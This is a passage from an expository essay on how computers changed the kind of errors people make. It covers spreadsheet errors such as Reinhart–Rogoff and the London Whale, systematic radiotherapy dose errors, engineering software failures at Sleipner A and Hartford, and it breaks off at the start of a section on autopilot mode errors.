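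Each formula correctly averaged the 15 rows it referred to, so nothing in the result showed that five of the 20 countries were missing. Someone adding up the columns by hand might skip a country, but would be unlikely to skip the same five in every column. Reinhart and Rogoff (2013), in *Errata*, confirmed that the error affected all four debt categories and their longer data series, which went back before 1900.

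Of the five countries, apparently only Belgium, with 26 years of high debt, had a figure to lose in the category above 90%. Australia and Canada also had years of high debt, but these were missing from the postwar calculation for a separate reason. Herndon and colleagues argued that Reinhart and Rogoff had selectively excluded those years, along with some for New Zealand. They also objected that the paper weighted each country equally, however many years it had spent in a category. The erratum shows how much the corrections that Reinhart and Rogoff accepted changed the result.

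| Calculation of average growth with debt above 90% of GDP, 1946–2009 | Result |
|---|---|
| As published in 2010 | −0.1% |
| With the five countries restored | 0.3% |
| With missing New Zealand years also restored, using the original data source | 1.0% |
| With missing New Zealand years also restored, using national historical statistics | 2.0% |

Herndon and colleagues calculated 2.2%, so the wrong range explains only a few tenths of a point of a gap of more than two points. The choice of data source for one small country mattered much more, and checking the formulas would not have called that choice into question.

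The wrong range was a Eureka error, Panko and Halverson's term for an error that is obvious once somebody points it out. Rogoff (2013) admitted this coding error but accused the critics of misrepresentation and selective omission on other points.

The error went uncorrected for about three years. In that time, the US House of Representatives passed a budget plan in 2013 that cited the result as its only evidence on how high debt affects growth, according to the journal version of Herndon and colleagues' critique. Herndon and colleagues had been unable to reproduce the result from the data on Reinhart and Rogoff's website, and they found the error only after the two economists sent them the working spreadsheet on 4 April 2013. They published their critique 11 days later.

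### A sum for an average, and genes turned into dates

A wrong range leaves data out of a calculation, and a wrong operation can distort every result a formula produces. In 2012 JPMorgan lost billions of dollars on trades by a London trader nicknamed the "London Whale". Thorne and Collins (2026) recount in *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* that a spreadsheet model the bank used to estimate its potential losses divided by a sum instead of an average.

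The calculation was meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of its old and new values. If a rate rises from 4 to 6, the change is 2 and the average is 5, so the relative change is 40%. The model divided by the sum instead, which in this example is 10 and gives 20%. Because the sum of two numbers is always twice their average, the model halved every relative change and made the market look less volatile than it was.

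This error was systematic, meaning it was the same in every case and did not average out. A clerk with a calculator might divide by the wrong number on a few lines, which would stand out. When the same formula fills a whole column, every line is wrong in the same proportion, as when a miscalibrated radiotherapy machine repeats its error at every treatment. The bank's own inquiry also criticized the conditions around the model, which staff had approved under pressure and with too few resources, and which they ran by copying and pasting data by hand.

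Sometimes the program changes a correct entry. Biologists refer to genes by short symbols, and one of these was SEPT1. If a researcher enters SEPT1 in Excel, the program converts it to the date September 1. One date is easy to miss in a list of thousands of genes.

Thorne and Collins cite a 2016 analysis of 35,175 Excel files published alongside scientific papers, which found corrupted gene names throughout the literature. This is a common-cause error, one that many people make because they share a tool. Training each laboratory separately would have been slow, so in 2020 the committee that names human genes renamed some of them. A 2021 follow-up study found that the errors were still appearing.

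### Thirty years of public failures

In September 2026, Thorne and Collins published an analysis mainly of the "horror stories" list kept by the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group, a network of researchers and practitioners. They sorted 121 incidents from 1995 to 2026 into twelve categories. Ordinary errors accounted for 71 of the incidents: 35 in formulas or logic, 19 in data entry, and 17 in moving or rearranging data.

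| Number of incidents | 1995–2009 | 2010–14 | 2015–19 | 2020–26 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, entry and handling errors | 9 | 24 | 18 | 20 | 71 |
| Hidden or embedded data | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| All other categories | 6 | 11 | 7 | 14 | 38 |
| All incidents | 16 | 36 | 27 | 42 | 121 |

Ordinary errors changed little between the earliest of these cases and one of the latest. In 1995 an accountant at Fidelity's Magellan fund left the minus sign off a $1.3 billion loss, which turned it into a gain and threw the fund's estimated payout to shareholders off by $2.6 billion. In 2024 Norway's sovereign wealth fund announced that a wrongly entered date had cost it about $92 million.

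These cases suggest that computers don't simply remove slips and leave people with mistakes. Spreadsheets remove slips in arithmetic, but people still make slips when they type numbers, point at cells and paste columns. The Fidelity accountant could have left off the same minus sign on paper. But a spreadsheet carries such a slip into every dependent figure without anyone having to write down the intermediate steps, where a person might have noticed that a loss had become a gain.

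The clearest rise was in hidden data, where a file contains information that the sender cannot see or has forgotten. In 2022, hidden rows in a UK Ministry of Defence spreadsheet exposed the details of about 18,700 Afghan applicants. This put some of them in danger, and the government secretly resettled people at great cost. The leak could have happened even if every calculation in the file was correct. Unlike a missing minus sign, this error depends on the computer, because a paper printout would have shown only what was on the page.

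The rise may partly reflect how the researchers found the cases. They added 28 reports to the older archive through a structured search covering mid-2024 to 2026, so the last period received more attention than the others. The table also leaves out how many spreadsheets people were using, so it cannot show whether any type of error became more or less common per spreadsheet.

Public disasters are a poor sample of spreadsheet errors. An error becomes publicly known only if it did visible damage, someone traced it to a spreadsheet, and a journalist or official reported it. These cases are therefore not evidence that spreadsheet errors are usually serious. They may also exaggerate the share of simple slips, since a missing minus sign is easier to identify and report than a subtly wrong model. In the laboratory, Panko and Halverson found that only 23% of errors were mechanical, while 45% were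 logic errors and 31% were omissions.

Powell and colleagues' audit of 25 spreadsheets gives a better idea of the damage errors usually do, although the developers volunteered their own files. Of the 117 confirmed errors, 47 had no effect on any result, often because the wrong cell happened to contain the same value as the right one. The auditors could calculate a percentage change for 66 of the others, and 47 of these changed the result by less than 10%. Four changed it by more than 100%, and the largest dollar error was over $100 million. Some developers knew a formula was not quite right but left it because the answer was close enough.

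## Radiotherapy: one wrong setting repeated at every treatment

A wrong value in a spreadsheet passes to the cells that depend on it. In radiotherapy, which treats cancer with beams of radiation, a wrong value can also pass from one day to the next. Treatment usually consists of daily sessions for five to seven weeks, and the machine uses the same settings each time, so a wrong setting that nobody notices causes the same error in every session.

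The settings for each field, meaning one beam from one direction, include its angle and size, the number of monitor units (the machine's measure of how much radiation to deliver), and any wedge, a device that weakens the beam towards one side. Planners work out these values before the first session, and therapists set up the machine and the patient each day.

### From the paper chart to the stored record

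Therapists originally set the machine by hand from a paper chart, so they could make a new slip at each session. Hospitals began using record-and-verify systems in the 1970s. These store the prescribed settings in a database and compare them with the machine's actual settings before each beam. If the two differ by more than a set tolerance, the beam will not switch on.

Checking the machine against the record catches a therapist who forgets a wedge, because the record calls for one and the machine doesn't have it. But if someone left the wedge out when typing the settings into the record, a machine without a wedge matches the record, and treatment goes ahead that way every day. The check would then block treatment if a therapist inserted the correct wedge.

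The Royal College of Radiologists' *Towards Safer Radiotherapy* (2008) describes a British case of this kind. Staff copying a plan from paper into the system left out the wedge for one of a patient's two fields. Neither the check on data entry nor the daily checks picked this up, and the patient had 14 sessions without the wedge, an overdose of about 135%. A therapist who forgot the wedge at one session would have caused roughly a fourteenth of the excess.

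### Errors that average out and errors that do not

A random error, unlike a systematic one, varies from case to case and tends to average out. Suppose that the dose at each session is too high or too low by a random amount, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical size of the error) of σ. If the errors are independent, the variance of their sum over n sessions is nσ², so the standard deviation of the sum is σ√n. Dividing by n gives the standard deviation of the average error:

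σ/√n

With a random error of 10% at each of 30 sessions, the total dose is typically off by 10%/√30, or about 1.8%. A systematic error of 10% repeats at every session, so the total dose is still off by 10%.

| Error in the dose | Typical error in total dose, 1 session | 5 sessions | 30 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 10% at each session | 10% | 4.5% | 1.8% |
| Systematic, 10% at each session | 10% | 10% | 10% |
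| One slip of 10%, all other sessions correct | 10% | 2% | 0.3% |

If each of n sessions has a random error σ and the same systematic error b, the typical error in the total dose is √(b² + σ²/n). A 10% random error combined with a 3% systematic one gives 3.5% after 30 sessions, most of it from the systematic part. A tool that removes daily slips may therefore improve the total dose less than the number of slips suggests. Averaging also cannot fully offset one huge overdose with a few smaller doses, because tissue damage rises more steeply than the dose when a single session is very large.

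### Mistakes stopped and mistakes repeated

*Clinical experience with a computerized record and verify system* (Podmaniczky, Mohan and colleagues, 1985) reports that an early record-and-verify system prevented about 150 "significant" mistakes per machine per year. The team adjusted the system's tolerances with experience, partly to reduce false alarms.

Later studies counted the errors that still reached patients. Macklis and colleagues (1998) reviewed a year of treatment at the Cleveland Clinic. *Facilitation of radiotherapeutic error by computerized record and verify systems* (Patton, Gaffney and Moeller, 2003) reviewed errors that therapists at the University of Utah had reported over a year.

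| Study | What it counted | Number | Rate | Errors involving the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podmaniczky and colleagues | Mistakes the system stopped | About 150 per machine per year | 1.0% of fields | – |
| Macklis and colleagues | Errors that reached patients | 59 errors in 93,332 fields | 0.18% of fields | 9 |
| Patton and colleagues | Errors that reached patients | 38 errors in 22,542 treatments | 0.17% of treatments | 9 |

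The Cleveland rate of 0.18%, which the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Errors in Radiation Therapy* (2009) also reports, equals about 168 fields, so the 59 errors affected an average of nearly three fields each. In Utah, the system contributed to errors in which therapists treated the wrong patient or site, or overrode the software and used the wrong data file. Patton and colleagues found that therapists had relied too heavily on the computer in all nine cases.

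The early system stopped a mistake in 1.0% of fields, 25 times the 0.04% of Utah treatments in which the system contributed to one. Judging by these rates alone, the systems prevented many more errors than they caused. But a blocked slip would probably have affected only one session, while a wrong stored value can be repeated for weeks. The system-related errors would have to last about 25 sessions on average to cancel the benefit, and some, such as treating the wrong patient, usually last only one day.

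This comparison is rough because the figures come from different hospitals about 15 years apart. A treatment usually has several fields, so comparing a rate per field with a rate per treatment understates the benefit. But the Utah therapists reported their own errors and presumably missed some, and without the software, therapists might have noticed some of the slips it blocked.

Other evidence suggests that manual data entry is a weak point. According to the Pennsylvania review, Leunens and colleagues (1990) found that staff introduced nearly half of all major dose deviations, those above 5%, while entering data by hand. The review also reports that Fraass and colleagues found errors in 0.21% of manual treatments but only 0.085% of computer-controlled ones. The lower rate is good evidence that automation reduces errors, but it doesn't show how long each error lasted.

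### Which check catches which error

In *Errors in radiation oncology* (2005), Klein, Drzymala and colleagues traced how wrong settings could reach patients at a US clinic with seven treatment machines. The clinic's software could not transfer complete plans electronically, so staff typed in the settings and a physicist reviewed them.

In one scenario, a planner recorded a 4 cm sideways shift of the treatment table in the wrong direction. The physicist did not check the shift, and the therapists did not compare the patient's position with the planned image. A dose detector on the patient's skin gave no warning because the beam was delivering the right dose in the wrong place. The doctor found the error on an image taken with the treatment beam, and staff corrected it before the next session.

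A detector at the centre of the beam won't reveal a reversed wedge, because the dose there is the same whichever way round the wedge is. Yet with two opposed beams and steep wedges, the dose 8 cm to the side could be wrong by as much as 80%. In Klein and colleagues' scenario, a physicist caught this error in the weekly chart review, and the clinic responded by placing the detectors off-centre.

The clinic also switched off the record-and-verify displays in the treatment rooms, so therapists had to set up patients from the paper chart. If they had used the stored values, the software would have been comparing those values with themselves. With two separate sources, a wrong entry in either could show up as a mismatch. Electronic transfer from the planning system would have prevented several of these errors, but it would also have copied any errors in the plan.

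### A correction applied twice for nine years

In 1982 a British hospital began using a new planning computer. Over the next nine years, 1,045 patients received between 5% and 30% less radiation than their doctors had prescribed, according to the UK government's *Safer radiotherapy*. The Royal College of Radiologists puts the figures at 1,094 patients and 20% to 30%. The Independent identified the hospital as the North Staffordshire Royal Infirmary.

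The error arose when the hospital introduced isocentric treatment. In the traditional set-up, the patient's skin is at a fixed distance from the radiation source, often 100 cm. In isocentric treatment, the tumour is at that distance, so the skin is closer to the source and the beam is stronger there. Fewer monitor units are therefore needed. The planning computer already made this correction, but staff misunderstood how it did the calculation and made the correction again.

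In a simplified example, a tumour is 100 cm from the source and 10 cm below the skin, so the skin is 90 cm from the source. Because the beam weakens with the square of the distance, the correction is (90/100)² = 0.81. Applying it twice gives the patient 19% less than the prescribed dose. By the same calculation, the dose would be 6% too low for a tumour 3 cm deep and 29% too low for one 16 cm deep, which is close to the range in the government's account. The size of the error varied between patients, but it always lowered the dose and was repeated at every session.

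The department was short of staff, had unclear responsibilities, and had not fully tested the planning computer before its first use. Once the error was in the routine, nothing about any one patient looked unusual. An underdose is also hard to notice. Too much radiation causes visible burns, but the only sign of too little may be that the cancer returns, which can also happen after correct treatment.

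An overdose at Exeter in 1988 came to light much sooner. Staff had wrongly calibrated a machine after fitting a new radioactive source, and no one repeated the measurement independently. The machine gave 207 patients 25% too much radiation. According to Hansard (1988), the record of the UK Parliament, the new source went in on 12 February and the staff dealing with patients raised the matter on 12 July. *Radiation dose error undetected for 10 years* (1992), in the British Medical Journal, reports that after Exeter many radiotherapists wondered whether a systematic underdose might be going unnoticed somewhere.

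An outside measurement can find such errors if it covers the faulty step. Thwaites, Williams and colleagues (1992), in *A dosimetric intercomparison of megavoltage photon beams in UK radiotherapy centres*, measured doses at all 64 UK centres, using a block of material that absorbs radiation much as the body does. They first measured each beam's basic output, which was within 3% of the hospital's stated dose for 97% of beams. One measurement helped to uncover a large discrepancy.

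Measuring output would have exposed the Exeter error but not the double correction, because the North Staffordshire machines were delivering exactly what staff had set. The team's second test would have been more likely to reveal the double correction. Each centre planned a three-field treatment, and the team compared the measured dose with the calculated one. If North Staffordshire had planned the treatment isocentrically and calculated the monitor units in its usual way, the measured dose would have been lower than the calculated one. A similar test in 1982 could have prevented the episode.

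Whether an error is random or systematic depends on which group is considered. In the survey, the differences between stated and measured output across the country were scattered around zero, with a standard deviation of about 1.5%. But for the patients of a hospital whose beam is 3% too strong, the error is systematic, just as a fault in a widely used AI model is systematic for everyone who relies on it.

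### Glasgow, 2006

Between 5 and 31 January 2006, Lisa Norris, a 15-year-old with a brain tumour, received 19 overdoses at the Beatson Oncology Centre in Glasgow, for a total dose 58% higher than intended. She suffered serious radiation burns and died that October, aged 16. An official inquiry traced the overdose mainly to one wrong entry on a planning form, which senior staff missed when they checked the form, according to Reuters' *Paperwork error led to teen's radiation overdose*.

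The wrong entry followed a change in who did part of the calculation. Before a software upgrade, staff always copied across the monitor units for a standard dose, and a later step scaled them up to the dose the patient needed at each session. After the upgrade, the software could transfer units that were already scaled, as *Lisa Norris' Death by Software Changes* (2010), a blog analysis, explains. (The blog overstates the overdose as almost twice the intended dose.) The centre had switched to the new method for most patients but kept the old one for highly complex plans such as Norris's, and not all staff knew this.

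Units that were already scaled therefore went into a form that expected unscaled ones, and the later step scaled them again. For example, if the standard dose is 1 Gy (gray, the unit of absorbed dose) and a session calls for 1.5 Gy, scaling twice delivers 2.25 Gy, 50% too much. In the North Staffordshire error, too, people were still doing by hand a step that a computer had taken over. In both cases each calculation was arithmetically correct, and a record-and-verify system would have found that the machine's setting matched the wrong figure.

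A dose detector on the patient at the first session would probably have exposed the Glasgow error. The excess after one session would have been about 3% of the planned total, and staff can usually compensate for an error found this early. The Royal College of Radiologists recommended such measurements at the start of treatment for most patients. The expected reading must be calculated from the prescription, because if staff calculate it from the same wrong monitor units, it will match the detector's reading and the measurement will not reveal the error.

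The International Commission on Radiological Protection's *Preventing Accidental Exposures from New External Beam Radiation Therapy Technologies* (2009) recommended re-testing equipment after software updates. It also warned that experienced staff can no longer rely on noticing when a number looks wrong. They could check the monitor units for two to four simple fields by hand to within a few percent, but this is impossible with newer techniques that vary the beam's intensity. A physicist in ecancer's *Reducing data transfer error in radiation therapy* estimated that a plan had about 20 values to check in the 1990s, compared with about 100,000 now.

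Software can do this checking, but it prevents errors only if staff believe its results. At the Edinburgh Cancer Centre in 2015, a mistake in a manual calculation doubled a patient's dose, and an independent program correctly calculated that the dose was 100% too high. According to the Scottish Government's *Unintended overexposure of a patient during radiotherapy treatment*, the therapists thought the program was wrong and asked a physicist for help. The physicist somehow got a result that seemed to confirm the manual figure, and the patient received all five sessions at double the dose.

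### Classifying errors by where they happen

After the Exeter overdose, British radiotherapy departments developed their own systems for recording errors, but these differed so much that it was hard to compare errors between hospitals. The Royal College of Radiologists' 2008 scheme gives each error a severity level from 1 (an incident the hospital must report to a regulator) to 5 (a breach of procedure that does not directly affect treatment). A separate code marks the point in the process where the error began, and further codes mark later points that contributed to the outcome. These codes distinguish errors that give the patient the same wrong dose but need different remedies. For example, a wedge missing for a whole course gets a data entry code if a copying error caused it and an equipment code if a machine fault did.

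The government's analysis covered 63,078 voluntary reports of errors and near misses from August 2009 to June 2020. It examined 9,680 that involved work patients rarely see, such as setting up equipment, testing machines and making the devices that hold patients still. Most of these were faults in taking images during treatment. About 97% of the remaining 3,330 had little or no effect on patients.

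However, according to the analysis, errors in this part of the process offer more opportunity for systematic failures that affect many patients. Since a hospital may report such a failure as one event, a count of reports can hide the number of people involved. In the earlier figures from the Royal College of Radiologists, UK hospitals reported 181 incidents affecting 338 patients between May 2000 and August 2006. Four of these incidents, about 2%, affected 4, 11, 14 and 132 patients, or nearly half of the total.

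The clinical effects of these four incidents were small in every case. The worst outcomes came from errors in individual treatments. In 29 incidents, the patient received over 10 Gy more than intended. Seven of these came from planning the wrong site or using the wrong prescription, and another seven from misreading or not following the set-up details at the machine. Four (14%) came from wrong manual entries in record-and-verify systems, which is similar to the system's share of errors in Cleveland. Hospitals did not have to report underdoses, though, so incidents like the one in North Staffordshire would mostly be missing from these figures.

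Reports since 2017 have also recorded a root cause. Among the 3,330 reports on less visible work, staff named equipment failure in 64% of those where they gave a cause, and a slip or lapse in only 8%. But across the whole process, from referral to treatment, slips and lapses were still the most common root cause, decades after hospitals began using computers to prevent them.

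## Engineering software: wrong results that look exact

A radiotherapy team can measure the dose a patient receives and compare it with the prescription. Engineers can rarely test a bridge or roof at full size before people depend on it, so they rely on calculation. Before computers, they calculated with slide rules and printed tables, and drafters drew each view of the structure by hand.

A slide rule gives only about three digits and does not show where the decimal point goes. The user has to estimate the size of the answer, so every calculation includes a rough check. But long calculations gave many chances for slips in arithmetic and copying, and engineers often had to simplify the structure to keep the work manageable. Software removed most of those slips, but it also removed the need for the estimate, because a computer places the decimal point itself. It also prints as many digits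 as the programmer chose.

### False precision

A result is falsely precise when it is stated more exactly than its inputs or model justify. It is inaccurate when it differs from the true value, and it can have either fault without the other. If a beam sags by 4.2 mm, an estimate of "about 8 mm" is inaccurate but not falsely precise. A printed result of 4.20318 mm is accurate, but falsely precise if the engineer knew the load only roughly.

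Suppose that a concrete beam spans 7 m between two supports and carries an evenly spread load. The sag in the middle is:

δ = 5wL⁴ / (384EI)

Here w is the load per metre, L is the span, E is the stiffness of the concrete, and I measures how well the cross-section's shape resists bending. For a load of 12 kN per metre, a stiffness of 30 GPa, and a beam 300 mm wide and 500 mm deep (I = 0.003125 m⁴), a computer prints 4.00167 mm.

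Suppose the engineer knows the span exactly, but knows w, E and I only to within 10% each. If the three errors are independent, the uncertainty in the sag is √(10² + 10² + 10²), or about 17%, so the result is 4.0 ± 0.7 mm. If all three errors push the sag in the same direction, it could be as low as 3.0 mm or as high as 5.4 mm. Even the first printed digit is in doubt, and the other five are meaningless. Errors in the span would matter more because the formula raises it to the fourth power, so a beam 10% longer sags 46% more.

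The formula also assumes that the ends of the beam can rotate freely on their supports. If heavy columns hold the ends rigid, the sag is only a fifth as large, or 0.8 mm. Real joints fall in between. The choice of model can therefore matter far more than a 10% error in the inputs, and a reader cannot detect either problem from the printed digits.

### How the answer depends on the mesh

Simple formulas exist only for simple shapes. For an aircraft wing or an oil platform, engineers use finite element analysis, which divides the structure into a mesh of small elements joined at points such as their corners. The program assumes that each element can deform only in simple ways. It calculates how far each joining point must move for the forces there to balance the loads, then uses those movements to work out the stress inside each element. The result is an approximation that generally improves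 as the elements get smaller, but a finer mesh takes more computing time.

When water presses evenly along a wall, the shear force, which tends to slide one slice of the wall past the next, is zero in the middle and rises in a straight line to a maximum at the two ends. NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), a worked study from an engineering simulation association, shows that a simple rectangular element gives the average shear over its own length. An engineer who takes the last element's value as the shear at the end of the wall will therefore underestimate it. With N equal elements along the wall, the result is too low by a fraction 1/N of the true value, so a coarse mesh can cause a large error.

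| Elements along the wall | Shear at the end, as a share of the true value | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 25% |
| 6 | 83% | 17% |
| 16 | 94% | 6% |

An engineer who knows that the shear rises in a straight line can extend the line to the end of the wall and get the exact value, even from a coarse mesh. But this works only for rectangular elements. When NAFEMS tried skewed elements like those in the Sleipner A model, the calculated shear was 48% too low even at the element's centre, and 62% too low as an estimate for the end of the wall.

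### The loss of Sleipner A

Sleipner A was a gas platform for the North Sea. Its concrete base was a cluster of 24 hollow cells, four of which extended upwards as shafts to support the deck. Small triangular gaps between the cells, called tricells, were open at the top and filled with seawater when the base was low in the water. The walls between a flooded tricell and a nearly empty shaft had to hold back the full pressure of the seawater.

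On 23 August 1991, the builder, Norwegian Contractors, was lowering the base into a fjord near Stavanger to prepare for fitting the deck. When the base was about 5 m short of the planned depth, a tricell wall gave way. The pumps could not keep up, and the base sank within 18 minutes. Everyone on board escaped, but the total loss was about $700 million.

The owner, Statoil, traced the failure partly to the finite element analysis, which had divided the base into 23,000 elements. In the area that failed, the calculated shear forces were only 53% of the correct values, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991). Later accounts put the underestimate at 45% or 43% rather than 47%.

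*Resonating Cultures* (Wackers, 2004) uses internal reports and interviews to reconstruct how the engineers arrived at the mesh. They had made the walls thinner to save weight and then found that the tricell walls were too long for their thickness. They solved this by filling in the sharp corners with concrete, which shortened the walls but also cut the number of elements along them from six to four. The team thought having fewer elements made no difference to accuracy. In the simple case above, this change would raise the shortfall from 17% to 25%, so the number of elements probably explains only part of the 47%. The elements were also skewed by 13 and 26 degrees. The team's handbook reported generally good results for skews up to 45 degrees, and engineers had used similar elements on an earlier platform.

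Norwegian Contractors then sent the results, including the error, electronically to another firm, whose program calculated where the concrete needed steel reinforcement. Many of the figures never appeared in the printed report. Because the calculated shear was low, the program specified no stirrups (steel loops that help a wall resist shear) in the part that later failed. Someone proposed putting a minimum amount of steel at every level anyway, but the engineers rejected the idea because it would add weight and cost, and because they trusted the software.

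Engineers checked some results by hand, but the software chose which ones. According to Collins, Vecchio and colleagues in *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (2000), the programs tested several thousand locations under several hundred loads and picked out the critical ones. The programs did not select the ends of the tricell walls, because the same low shear figures made them look safe. Collins and colleagues also note that the designers specified outer walls 490 mm thick instead of 500 mm, a 2% refinement that suggests how exact the designers believed their calculations to be.

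### What a hand calculation would have shown

The shear at the ends of the wall does not depend on the mesh. By symmetry, each end carries half the load, so for a pressure p on a wall of length L the shear is:

V = pL/2

NAFEMS's simplified wall is 5 m long. At the planned depth, with about 70 m of water above, the pressure is roughly 700 kN per square metre, so each metre of the wall's height carries 3,500 kN and each end takes 1,750 kN. The analysis would have given about 930 kN at each end, a difference too large to be explained by rounding or uncertain loads.

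Even with the correct shear, the wall might have passed the design check, because the design code also overestimated its strength. Collins and colleagues found that the code predicted failure at a depth of 120 m, beyond the 105 m the design had to withstand (the planned 70 m times a safety factor of 1.5). The wall failed at about 65 m. Statoil's investigators also concluded that correct forces alone would not have produced a correct design, because the joint needed its own detailed analysis.

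The reinforcement was also poorly designed. The bars crossing the corner of the tricell did not extend far enough into the walls. Making them half a metre longer, or continuing the stirrups higher up, would have let the wall withstand about another 20 m of water, enough to survive the operation in the fjord, though without the full safety margin.

Wackers argues that there was "no error" until investigators constructed one in hindsight. A Norwegian professor had said that any second-year student with a slide rule could have seen that the results were wrong. Wackers replies that each decision met the standards of the time and passed several reviews. This defends the mesh well, since nobody broke a clear rule. It is less convincing about the missing check, because an engineer could have done the calculation without knowing that the platform would sink. Someone would have had to pick that wall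 out of thousands of locations, but there was a reason to look there. Wackers reports that cracks had formed in the tricell corners of an earlier platform, Statfjord A, in the 1970s.

### Hartford: the right sums for a different roof

A finer mesh does not correct a model that leaves out part of the structure or includes supports that do not exist. The roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut was a frame of steel bars covering 91 by 110 m. It collapsed under snow early on 18 January 1978, a few hours after about 5,000 people had watched a basketball game beneath it.

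A slender bar under compression can buckle, which means it suddenly bows sideways. The load it can take before buckling is proportional to 1/L², where L is the distance between braces. The designer assumed a distance of 4.57 m for the top bars, according to Engineers Ireland's *Hartford stadium collapse*. But *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte, 2001) reports the original investigation's finding that the outer bars had effective bracing only every 9.14 m. Doubling the distance cuts the buckling load to a quarter.

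The engineers' computer model also left out the smaller bracing members and applied the roof's weight only at the main joints. The investigators concluded that a fuller model would have revealed the instability. The worst overload in the top bars was 852%. Other investigators blamed a twisting form of buckling instead, but agreed that the design had gross errors.

Years before the collapse, measurements showed that the installed frame sagged twice as much as the computer had predicted. This was a warning, but the engineers replied that such differences between theory and reality were to be expected. They had used the computer's results to justify an unusual, money-saving design, then treated those results as approximate when the frame sagged more than predicted.

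### When engineers analyse the same building

Accidents show that a modelling choice can be disastrous, but not how much such choices usually vary. One way to measure that variation is to give several engineers the same problem. In *Uncertainty caused variability in preliminary structural design of buildings*, 16 Swedish structural engineers each checked the same five-storey concrete building. Their highest figure for the load on one column was three times the lowest.

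The highest and lowest answers exaggerate the typical difference. If the 16 answers were roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, a factor of three between the highest and lowest implies a standard deviation of about 30%. That is still a large spread for a task as basic as adding up the weight each column carries. The arithmetic is easy, but engineers have to decide how much load to allow for and how the floors share it among the columns. Software can print each answer to six digits without reducing the differences between them.

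Other work also found wide variation. For *Variability in Professional Design*, Bürge and Schneider (1994) had 32 experienced engineers analyse a simple concrete structure and work out its reinforcement, and they devoted much of their report to how the answers differed. *Structural variability due to the design process* estimated that uncertainty from the design process is equivalent to a standard deviation of 15% to 50% in a structure's strength, a range that covers differences between theories and types of structure as well as between designers. These studies do not show whether software has narrowed or widened the spread. Testing that would require the same engineers to solve the problem with and without software.

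### Drawings that agree with each other

Design software also changed the errors in drawings. On paper, a building's plan and the vertical slice through it are separate drawings, so a drafter who moved a wall on one could forget to move it on the other. A building model stores the wall only once, and the software produces every view from the model. The software also measures the dimensions and can search for clashes, such as an air duct that runs through a beam.

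This should greatly reduce coordination errors, but it also removes one sign of a mistake. When two paper drawings disagreed, a builder knew that at least one was wrong. If someone puts a wall in the wrong place in a building model, every view will show it in the same wrong place.

Copying can introduce errors of its own. An engineer can paste the drawing of a joint from an old project into a new one in seconds, with no drafting mistake, but the joint may not suit the new building. If a balcony sticks out 1.8 m instead of 1.2 m, the same load per metre bends its connection to the wall 2.25 times as hard, because the effect grows with the square of the length. People tend to reuse what worked before on similar problems, according to the University of Cambridge's *Thinking inside the box*. This is often sensible, but a joint's record of success applies only to similar conditions.

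### Settling too early

Psychologists and design researchers call this kind of attachment to an existing idea "design fixation". *Studying design fixation with a computer based task* quotes Jansson and Smith's 1991 definition, "blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts". The problem is old, but design software may make it worse because a detailed model takes a lot of work to change.

Robertson and Radcliffe (2009), in *Impact of CAD tools on creative problem solving in engineering design*, studied a team of six engineers developing an experimental rocket engine. One of the researchers worked in the team for long periods. As the computer models became more detailed, the engineers resisted ideas that would mean major changes, even when these would solve several problems or make the project less risky. Under time pressure, they sometimes chose the shape that was easiest to draw over the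 one that best met the requirements. A detailed model on the screen also made a rough idea look finished, a problem similar to false precision, and this discouraged new ideas in meetings.

Robertson and Radcliffe then surveyed users of three-dimensional design software and analysed 212 responses.

| What users reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Went beyond the requirements, aiming for "perfection" | Just over half |
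| Designs followed the requirements, whatever the tool | About a quarter |
| Limits of the tool, or of their skill with it, affected designs | 19% |
| Would build a highly structured model at once | 13% |
| Would keep a detailed design rather than switch to a better one | 5% |

The paper's conclusion describes premature fixation as quite widespread. Its results section describes the problem as real but not widespread, which fits the 5% better. The true share could be higher, because the question was hypothetical and people who are fixated may not realize it. The respondents were also mostly experienced volunteers from online forums. Among people who used the software constantly, 7% chose to keep the old design, compared with 1% of the others. But so few people gave this answer that the difference is weak evidence that heavy use causes fixation.

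The software also helped the rocket team picture and explain their ideas, and it was the survey respondents' most common way of working, even on early designs. The survey measured habits and attitudes, so it cannot show whether the finished products were worse.

### Petroski's warning and the reply

Henry Petroski, an American engineer who wrote about structural failures, saw another danger in the computer's speed. In a 1985 book quoted by Martin and Delatte, he argued that engineers working by hand generally settled for structures that were stronger than necessary. A computer lets them make every part as light as the rules allow, leaving "little room for error" in the calculations, the materials or the construction. He gave the Hartford roof as an example.

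The Sleipner case partly supports this. According to Wackers, trust in finite element analysis was one reason that Norwegian rules allowed smaller safety factors under certain conditions, which left less margin for errors in the analysis. But the designers also had to keep the walls thin because a platform base has to float. Norwegian Contractors had also built eleven similar platforms with the help of finite element analysis without losing one.

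Fixing the software would have taken too long, so engineers designed the replacement base for Sleipner A by hand, using the slide-rule-era techniques of the first such platforms. It was ready for its deck in April 1993, which shows that hand methods were good enough. People sometimes cite it as an argument for going back to older methods, but the comparison with the software is unfair because by then the designers knew exactly where the first base had failed.

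The best explanation of the failure also came from software. Collins and colleagues used a program with a more realistic model of how concrete cracks, and its first run predicted that the wall would fail at 62 m, close to the actual 65 m. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident*, a 1997 paper from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, recommended better teaching of basic mechanics and automatic warnings in commercial programs when a model risks serious error.

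In NAFEMS's analysis of the tricell wall, the hand calculation gave the shear exactly, but the bending and compression also depend on how much the surrounding concrete gives way. The hand calculation overestimated the bending by about 14%, which is on the safe side, and underestimated the compression by about 9%. Finite element analysis can correct errors of that size if the mesh is fine enough, and a hand calculation can reveal when the computer's answer is wrong by a factor of two.

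## Autopilots and satellite navigation: misreading what the machine is doing

An engineer who doubts a computer's answer can usually take an afternoon to check it. A pilot or a ship's officer has to judge an automatic system while the vehicle is moving, which requires knowing what mode the system is in. A mode is one of several states in which the same input has different effects. For example, caps lock determines whether the A key types a capital or a small letter.

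A mode error is an action that would be right in a different mode. These errors are likely when a machine has several modes, the same control means different things in each, and the display gives only a weak sign of the current mode. A password box meets all three conditions. Because it hides the letters, people don't discover that caps lock is on until the login fails.

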